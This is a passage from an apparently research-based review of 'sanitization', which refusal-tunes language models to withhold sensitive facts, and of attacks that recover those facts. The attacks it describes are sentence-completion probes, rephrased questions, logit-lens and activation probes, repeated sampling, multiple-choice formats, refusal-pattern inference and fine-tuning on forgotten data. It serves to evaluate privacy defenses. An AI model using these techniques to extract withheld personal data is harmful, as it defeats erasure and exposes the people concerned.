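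The developer also still has the original weights W0, which contain whatever the model memorized, and the forget set K_F, which lists every sensitive answer in plain text. Yuan and colleagues argue that keeping the original model violates the basic requirements of the right to be forgotten. A developer who wanted to answer an erasure request with sanitization would at least have to merge the LoRA correction into the weights, then delete the original model and K_F.

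## Can the withheld facts still be extracted?

Researchers have recovered many supposedly removed facts from models trained or edited to refuse or give an empty reply. Almost all of this evidence comes from tests of methods related to sanitization. Ishibashi and Shimodaira report that sanitization has "strong robustness against extraction attacks" (attempts to recover withheld information from a model), but they tested this with only seven prompts.

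Whether the withheld facts can be extracted depends largely on the attacker's access. An attacker with black-box access sees only the text that the model produces, while one with white-box access also has its weights and internal activations. Anyone who downloads a model with public weights has white-box access.

### The Julius Caesar test

Ishibashi and Shimodaira had ChatGPT write sentences that stop just before a name, then asked LLaMA-7B to complete them. Four of the sentences were attacks on a model sanitized against questions about Julius Caesar. The other three were controls, which the model was supposed to complete.

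| The sentence describes | Original LLaMA | Sanitized LLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| Caesar, by his career and death | Julius Caesar | ? I don't know. |
| Caesar's last wife | Calpurnia | ? |
| Cleopatra, by her relationship with Caesar | known as Cleopatra | called? |
| Cleopatra, partly by "two powerful Romans" | Cleopatra VII Philopator | ? |
| the last wife of Claudius (control) | Agrippina | ? Agrippina. |
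| Cleopatra, with no Romans mentioned (control) | Cleopatra | Cleopatra. |
| a Roman city buried by a volcano (control) | Pompeii | Pompeii. |

None of the four attacks produced a name, but only one produced the sanitization phrase. Ishibashi and Shimodaira count the others as blank answers. LLaMA seems to have turned the unfinished sentence into a question, and in the first case it then refused. A question mark alone is weak evidence of a refusal, because the reply about Claudius's wife also began with one and then gave her name.

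Ishibashi and Shimodaira interpret the mixed replies about Cleopatra as a sign that the model is selective, blocking what concerns Caesar while still being able to talk about Egypt. That interpretation is fair if the secret is the connection between the two people. If the secret is the name itself, the same result is a leak, since leaving the Romans out of the description was enough to obtain it. A phone number is this second kind of secret, so revealing it is a leak whichever prompt is used.

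The test was also undemanding, since LLaMA gave only one output per prompt and nobody reworded failed prompts or looked at the activations. In the larger test on trivia questions, the withheld answer appeared in 8.2 percent of full outputs without any attack. In the method's favor, the model also withheld names when completing sentences, even though its training data contained only questions.

### Twenty guesses at a deleted fact

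A more demanding test appeared in the same month as the sanitization paper. Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, allowed the attacker several guesses. An attack succeeds if the true answer y_i is anywhere in a set C_i of B candidates, so over N facts the success rate is

(1/N) Σ 1[y_i ∈ C_i],

where the bracket counts 1 if the answer is in the set and 0 otherwise. Several guesses are a realistic allowance. A thief can try a list of passwords, and a harasser can write to ten email addresses at once. A person who asked a company to delete an address would hardly be satisfied to find it on a list of twenty.

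Patil and colleagues edited GPT-J, one fact at a time, to give an empty reply in place of a fact it knew. Their white-box attacks used the logit lens to collect likely words from the intermediate layers. Their black-box attack collected replies to reworded versions of the question. The table gives success rates in percent with 20 guesses. CounterFact consists of factual sentences to complete, and zsRE consists of short questions drawn from Wikipedia. MEMIT is related to ROME but spreads each edit over several layers.

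| Editing method and trained reply | Data | Best white-box attack | Rephrased questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, "dummy" | CounterFact | 37.7 | 29.0 |
| ROME, "I don't know" | CounterFact | 55.9 | 32.8 |
| Fine-tuning one MLP matrix, empty reply | CounterFact | 80.7 | 61.7 |
| MEMIT, "dummy" | zsRE | 88.6 | 29.3 |

The headline result of 38 percent was measured with the meaningless reply "dummy", which Patil and colleagues preferred because it leaked less than "I don't know", the reply sanitization uses. The method in the third row is the closest to sanitization because it also fine-tunes MLP weights, and it did much worse than ROME with either reply. But it changed a single matrix to hide a single fact, whereas sanitization adapts all the MLP matrices and trains on 16 questions for each answer.

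Those extra questions may help, but Patil and colleagues found reason for doubt in another experiment. They added paraphrases to an edit that lowers the probability of the answer. This stopped attacks that used the same paraphrases, but attacks with new ones succeeded 29.3 percent of the time, compared with 22.8 percent when the edit used no paraphrases. A different defense, which flattened the predictions at the intermediate layers, cut the success rate of white-box attacks with ROME on CounterFact to 2.4 percent or less, but rephrased questions still succeeded 27.9 percent of the time.

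Some of these successes must be luck, because the answers were single tokens, such as the names of countries, and a list of 20 plausible countries will sometimes contain the right one. Patil and colleagues did not test a comparison model that had never learned the facts. *Nullify* (Zhai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did, using other attack prompts. Its Llama 2 7B model was fine-tuned without the invented TOFU authors it was asked about, but still produced the right words in 9.5 percent of cases on average, and in 21.0 percent when the prompt was a blank to fill or a list of options. That much luck would explain a good part of a 29 percent success rate, but little of a rate above 80 percent.

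### Questions, blanks and multiple choice

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) provide the most detailed evidence on refusal tuning itself in *RWKU*, a benchmark built on 200 famous people. They had Llama 3 8B generate questions about a person, replaced its answers with "I do not know the answer", and fine-tuned the model on the resulting question-answer pairs. They then tested it with new questions, adversarial questions that use tricks such as role play, and fill-in-the-blank probes made by removing a fact from a Wikipedia sentence.

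The table compares refusal tuning with gradient ascent (also called reverse fine-tuning) and negative preference optimization (NPO), a more stable method that also lowers the probability of the original text. The scores are recall, the percentage of the correct answer's words that appear in the reply, averaged over 100 people. The last column covers related facts that the model should keep.

| Method | Questions | Blanks | Adversarial questions | Neighboring questions |
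|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.4 | 85.9 | 77.7 | 85.3 |
| Refusal tuning, LoRA | 49.6 | 85.4 | 53.2 | 74.1 |
| Refusal tuning, all weights | 13.4 | 72.7 | 22.8 | 45.6 |
| Gradient ascent, LoRA | 53.2 | 67.0 | 61.8 | 80.4 |
| Gradient ascent, all weights | 31.6 | 39.1 | 46.7 | 73.6 |
| NPO, LoRA | 64.3 | 75.1 | 69.0 | 82.2 |
| NPO, all weights | 21.0 | 33.4 | 24.8 | 69.9 |

Refusal tuning with LoRA, which sanitization also uses, reduced recall on questions more than either of the other two methods did, but barely reduced it on fill-in-the-blank prompts. The model declined to say when a person was born, then filled in the year when given a sentence with the year left blank. Refusal tuning on all the weights nearly eliminated recall on questions, but recall on the blanks was still 72.7, about twice that of the other two methods. It also badly damaged recall of neighboring facts.

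Some results in the table favor refusal tuning. It had the lowest recall of the three methods on adversarial questions, both with LoRA and with all weights trained. It also remained stable when Jin and colleagues used it to make a model forget 10 to 50 people at once, while gradient ascent began to wreck the model at 30.

The damage to neighboring facts should not count against sanitization, because RWKU deliberately provides no retain set, and K_R is meant to prevent such damage. The fill-in-the-blank results are harder to discount, because retained questions teach a model when to keep answering and would not teach it to suppress a fact when completing a sentence. Neither result transfers exactly, since RWKU mostly asks for facts about a person, whereas sanitization withholds the person's name as the answer.

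Refusal tuning also failed on a smaller model. Phi-3 Mini scored 47.4 on the questions before training and 46.6 after it, even with all weights trained. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Zaradoukas, Gabrielli and colleagues (2026) reproduced a method that rewards Phi-3 for replies without forbidden words. The model's recall on fill-in-the-blank prompts about 20 people fell from 65.7 to 37.2 percent. Fine-tuning can therefore reduce recall on these prompts, but this method penalizes the forbidden words themselves, which the sanitization loss never does.

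In *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) measured how much refusal tuning reduces the probability of the correct answer in different kinds of ordinary prompt, none of which takes special skill to write. On Llama 3 8B, the probability fell by 58 percent for questions, 34 percent for fill-in-the-blank prompts, 19 percent when the model had to spell the answer out letter by letter, and 6 percent for multiple choice. The answer to a multiple-choice prompt is a label such as "A", which the refusal training did not cover.

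Even the 58 percent figure overstates how well the method works, because the probability of correct answers to questions about unrelated facts fell by 48 percent. The model also refused some of these questions, and Ye and colleagues suggest that it had partly learned to refuse anything phrased as a question. A retain set should reduce that problem. A developer could also add fill-in-the-blank and multiple-choice items to the sanitization set K_S, but an attacker can always look for a format the developer didn't think of. Ye and colleagues' own remedy, which redirects the model's internal representation of one person to that of another, lowered the multiple-choice figure by only 24.5 percent.

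### Asking the same question many times

A model chooses its words at random from a probability distribution unless the user or provider turns this off. A fact that is absent from one reply may therefore appear in the next. In the earlier John Smith example, the trained model might still give the real address 8 percent of the time and other addresses 2 percent of the time. If p is the probability of the real address, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent replies is

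1 − (1 − p)^n,

which for p = 0.08 and n = 20 is about 81 percent. The attacker could also guess which address is real, because it would come up far more often than any other.

The 8 percent figure is invented, but refusal training can leave substantial probability on the old answer. Zhai and colleagues reprint results for an "I don't know" method on TOFU. The trained model's replies shared almost no words with the true answers, yet it gave those answers a length-adjusted probability of about 0.60, compared with 0.15 for a model that was never trained on them. This measure mostly reflects how readily the model continues an answer already begun, so the risk from sampling alone may be smaller than 0.60 suggests.

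Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, tested repeated sampling directly, though not on a refusal-tuned model. After unlearning with NPO, a small Llama model scored 18.6 on questions about the TOFU authors it should have forgotten, on a scale where 100 means that every reply contains the truth. Over 64 sampled replies per question, its leakage score was 75.9. The original model scored 26.7 and 84.3, so unlearning gave little protection against repeated sampling. But the 64-sample scores are probably inflated. One unlearning method reached 96.7, higher than the original model, which suggests that some replies matched by chance or were counted as matches too leniently.

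The published results on sanitization cannot establish whether the withheld facts can still be extracted, because Ishibashi and Shimodaira used beam search, which looks for one highly probable reply. A model can refuse every time under beam search and still reveal a withheld address when its replies are sampled.

### What a refusal gives away

A model's refusal can itself reveal the secret. Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, give the example of a clinical assistant trained to conceal that a patient receives HIV treatment. If the assistant answers freely about other patients but refuses when asked about this one, it reveals the patient's connection to the treatment.

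Researchers tested whether an attacker could find a model's trained refusals without knowing in advance what to ask. The attacker had black-box access and a collection of prompts about information the model was meant to retain. An automated search drew candidate names and question patterns from those prompts. The models had undergone negative preference optimization (NPO), LUNAR (which steers activations toward those of a natural refusal) or direct preference optimization (DPO, which trains a model to prefer one reply over another). In the main test, with one entity or pair of entities to forget, the search identified the right one in every run.

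It also reconstructed an average of 95 percent of the forgotten questions on PISTOL, the benchmark of invented contracts, and 86 and 87 percent on two other benchmarks. A proposed question counted as correct if it covered the same topic as a real one, and about a third of those proposed for PISTOL were false alarms. The search relied on the forgotten names appearing in the retained prompts, so it would not find a person the attacker had never heard of.

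Withheld facts could be extracted even from models that suppressed the answers well. On PISTOL, the NPO models' replies had no overlap with the forgotten answers, yet Au and colleagues recovered the answers to 96 percent of the questions.

They did not test plain refusal tuning, but a fixed phrase like "I don't know" should be at least as easy to detect, though misplaced refusals would add some noise. If the withheld answer is public knowledge, the refusals alone may be enough to identify it. For example, someone who notices that a model refuses to name the author of "If" and the creator of Mowgli can work out that the missing name is Kipling. If the answer is not public, as with John Smith's address, the refusals would reveal only that something is being withheld.

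### Attackers who have the weights

An attacker with white-box access can try to get past the "I don't know" answers by examining the model's activations or training it further. This is possible even if the developer has merged the LoRA correction into the weights so that nobody can simply remove it.

Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a new output layer for each layer of several unlearned models, using that layer's activations on 80 percent of the questions about the facts to be forgotten, and tested it on the rest. The new output layers often recovered more than the models' own outputs revealed. For example, a model trained with NPO gave 2004 as the year of a party held for Elton John, while a new output layer applied to activations from a few layers earlier gave the correct year, 2005. The attack needs some of the forgotten answers to train on, so it is better suited to an auditor who already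 has them than to an outsider.

They also explain how a model can hide a fact from its output without losing it. A model computes its scores for the next token as WR + b, where R is the last activation vector and W and b are fixed weights. Suppose that there is a direction v for which

Wv = λ(1, 1, …, 1).

Moving R along v then adds the same amount to every token's score, so the probabilities do not change. Information stored along v does not show in the output, but a different output layer can recover it. This proves that a model can suppress information without erasing it, but not how often training produces this result.

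Further training can also bring back withheld information. Reisizadeh and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models for 75 steps on a small part of the news articles they were supposed to have forgotten. For the model unlearned with NPO, a score for repeating the articles word for word rose from 0.3 to 41.5, compared with 56.3 before unlearning. Part of this rise was probably new learning, because the test included the articles used for fine-tuning, and models unlearned with two other methods ended up well above 56.3. On TOFU, the same kind of attack raised the NPO model's score only from 18.6 to 20.4. None of these models had learned to refuse, so we don't know how quickly a sanitized model would start revealing the facts again.

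Even a model that has never seen the data can help an attacker who kept an older version trained on it. In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the small model Phi-1.5 on a set of news articles, then repeated the fine-tuning from the same starting point with a tenth of the articles removed. Given the first half of a removed article, the original fine-tuned model reproduced the rest exactly in 10.1 percent of cases, and the retrained model did so in 0.4 percent. Magnifying the differences between the two models' predictions raised the rate to 22.4 percent.

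When a public model is sanitized, the original is still in circulation. An attacker who wants one of the withheld trivia answers can ask the original LLaMA.

### Which threats sanitization can meet

Sanitization is best suited to accidental disclosure, where a user asks a direct question without trying to get around a refusal. Its own trivia results, which cover this case, show a large but incomplete reduction in leaks. It may also resist some common tricks for getting past a refusal, judging by refusal tuning's results in RWKU.

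Without further safeguards, a user who rewords a question or asks it many times has a fair chance of extracting a withheld fact. A provider who keeps the weights private can limit repeated queries and check each reply for the withheld facts before sending it. Checking replies would stop many leaks however the question was phrased, but it requires the provider to keep a list of the secrets, and it would miss an answer given as a multiple-choice label.

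If the developer publishes the weights, these controls no longer apply, and sanitization should not be the only protection for a fact that could harm someone. It is also unsuitable when the existence of the secret is sensitive, as with the patient's HIV treatment, because a consistent refusal can reveal that the secret exists.
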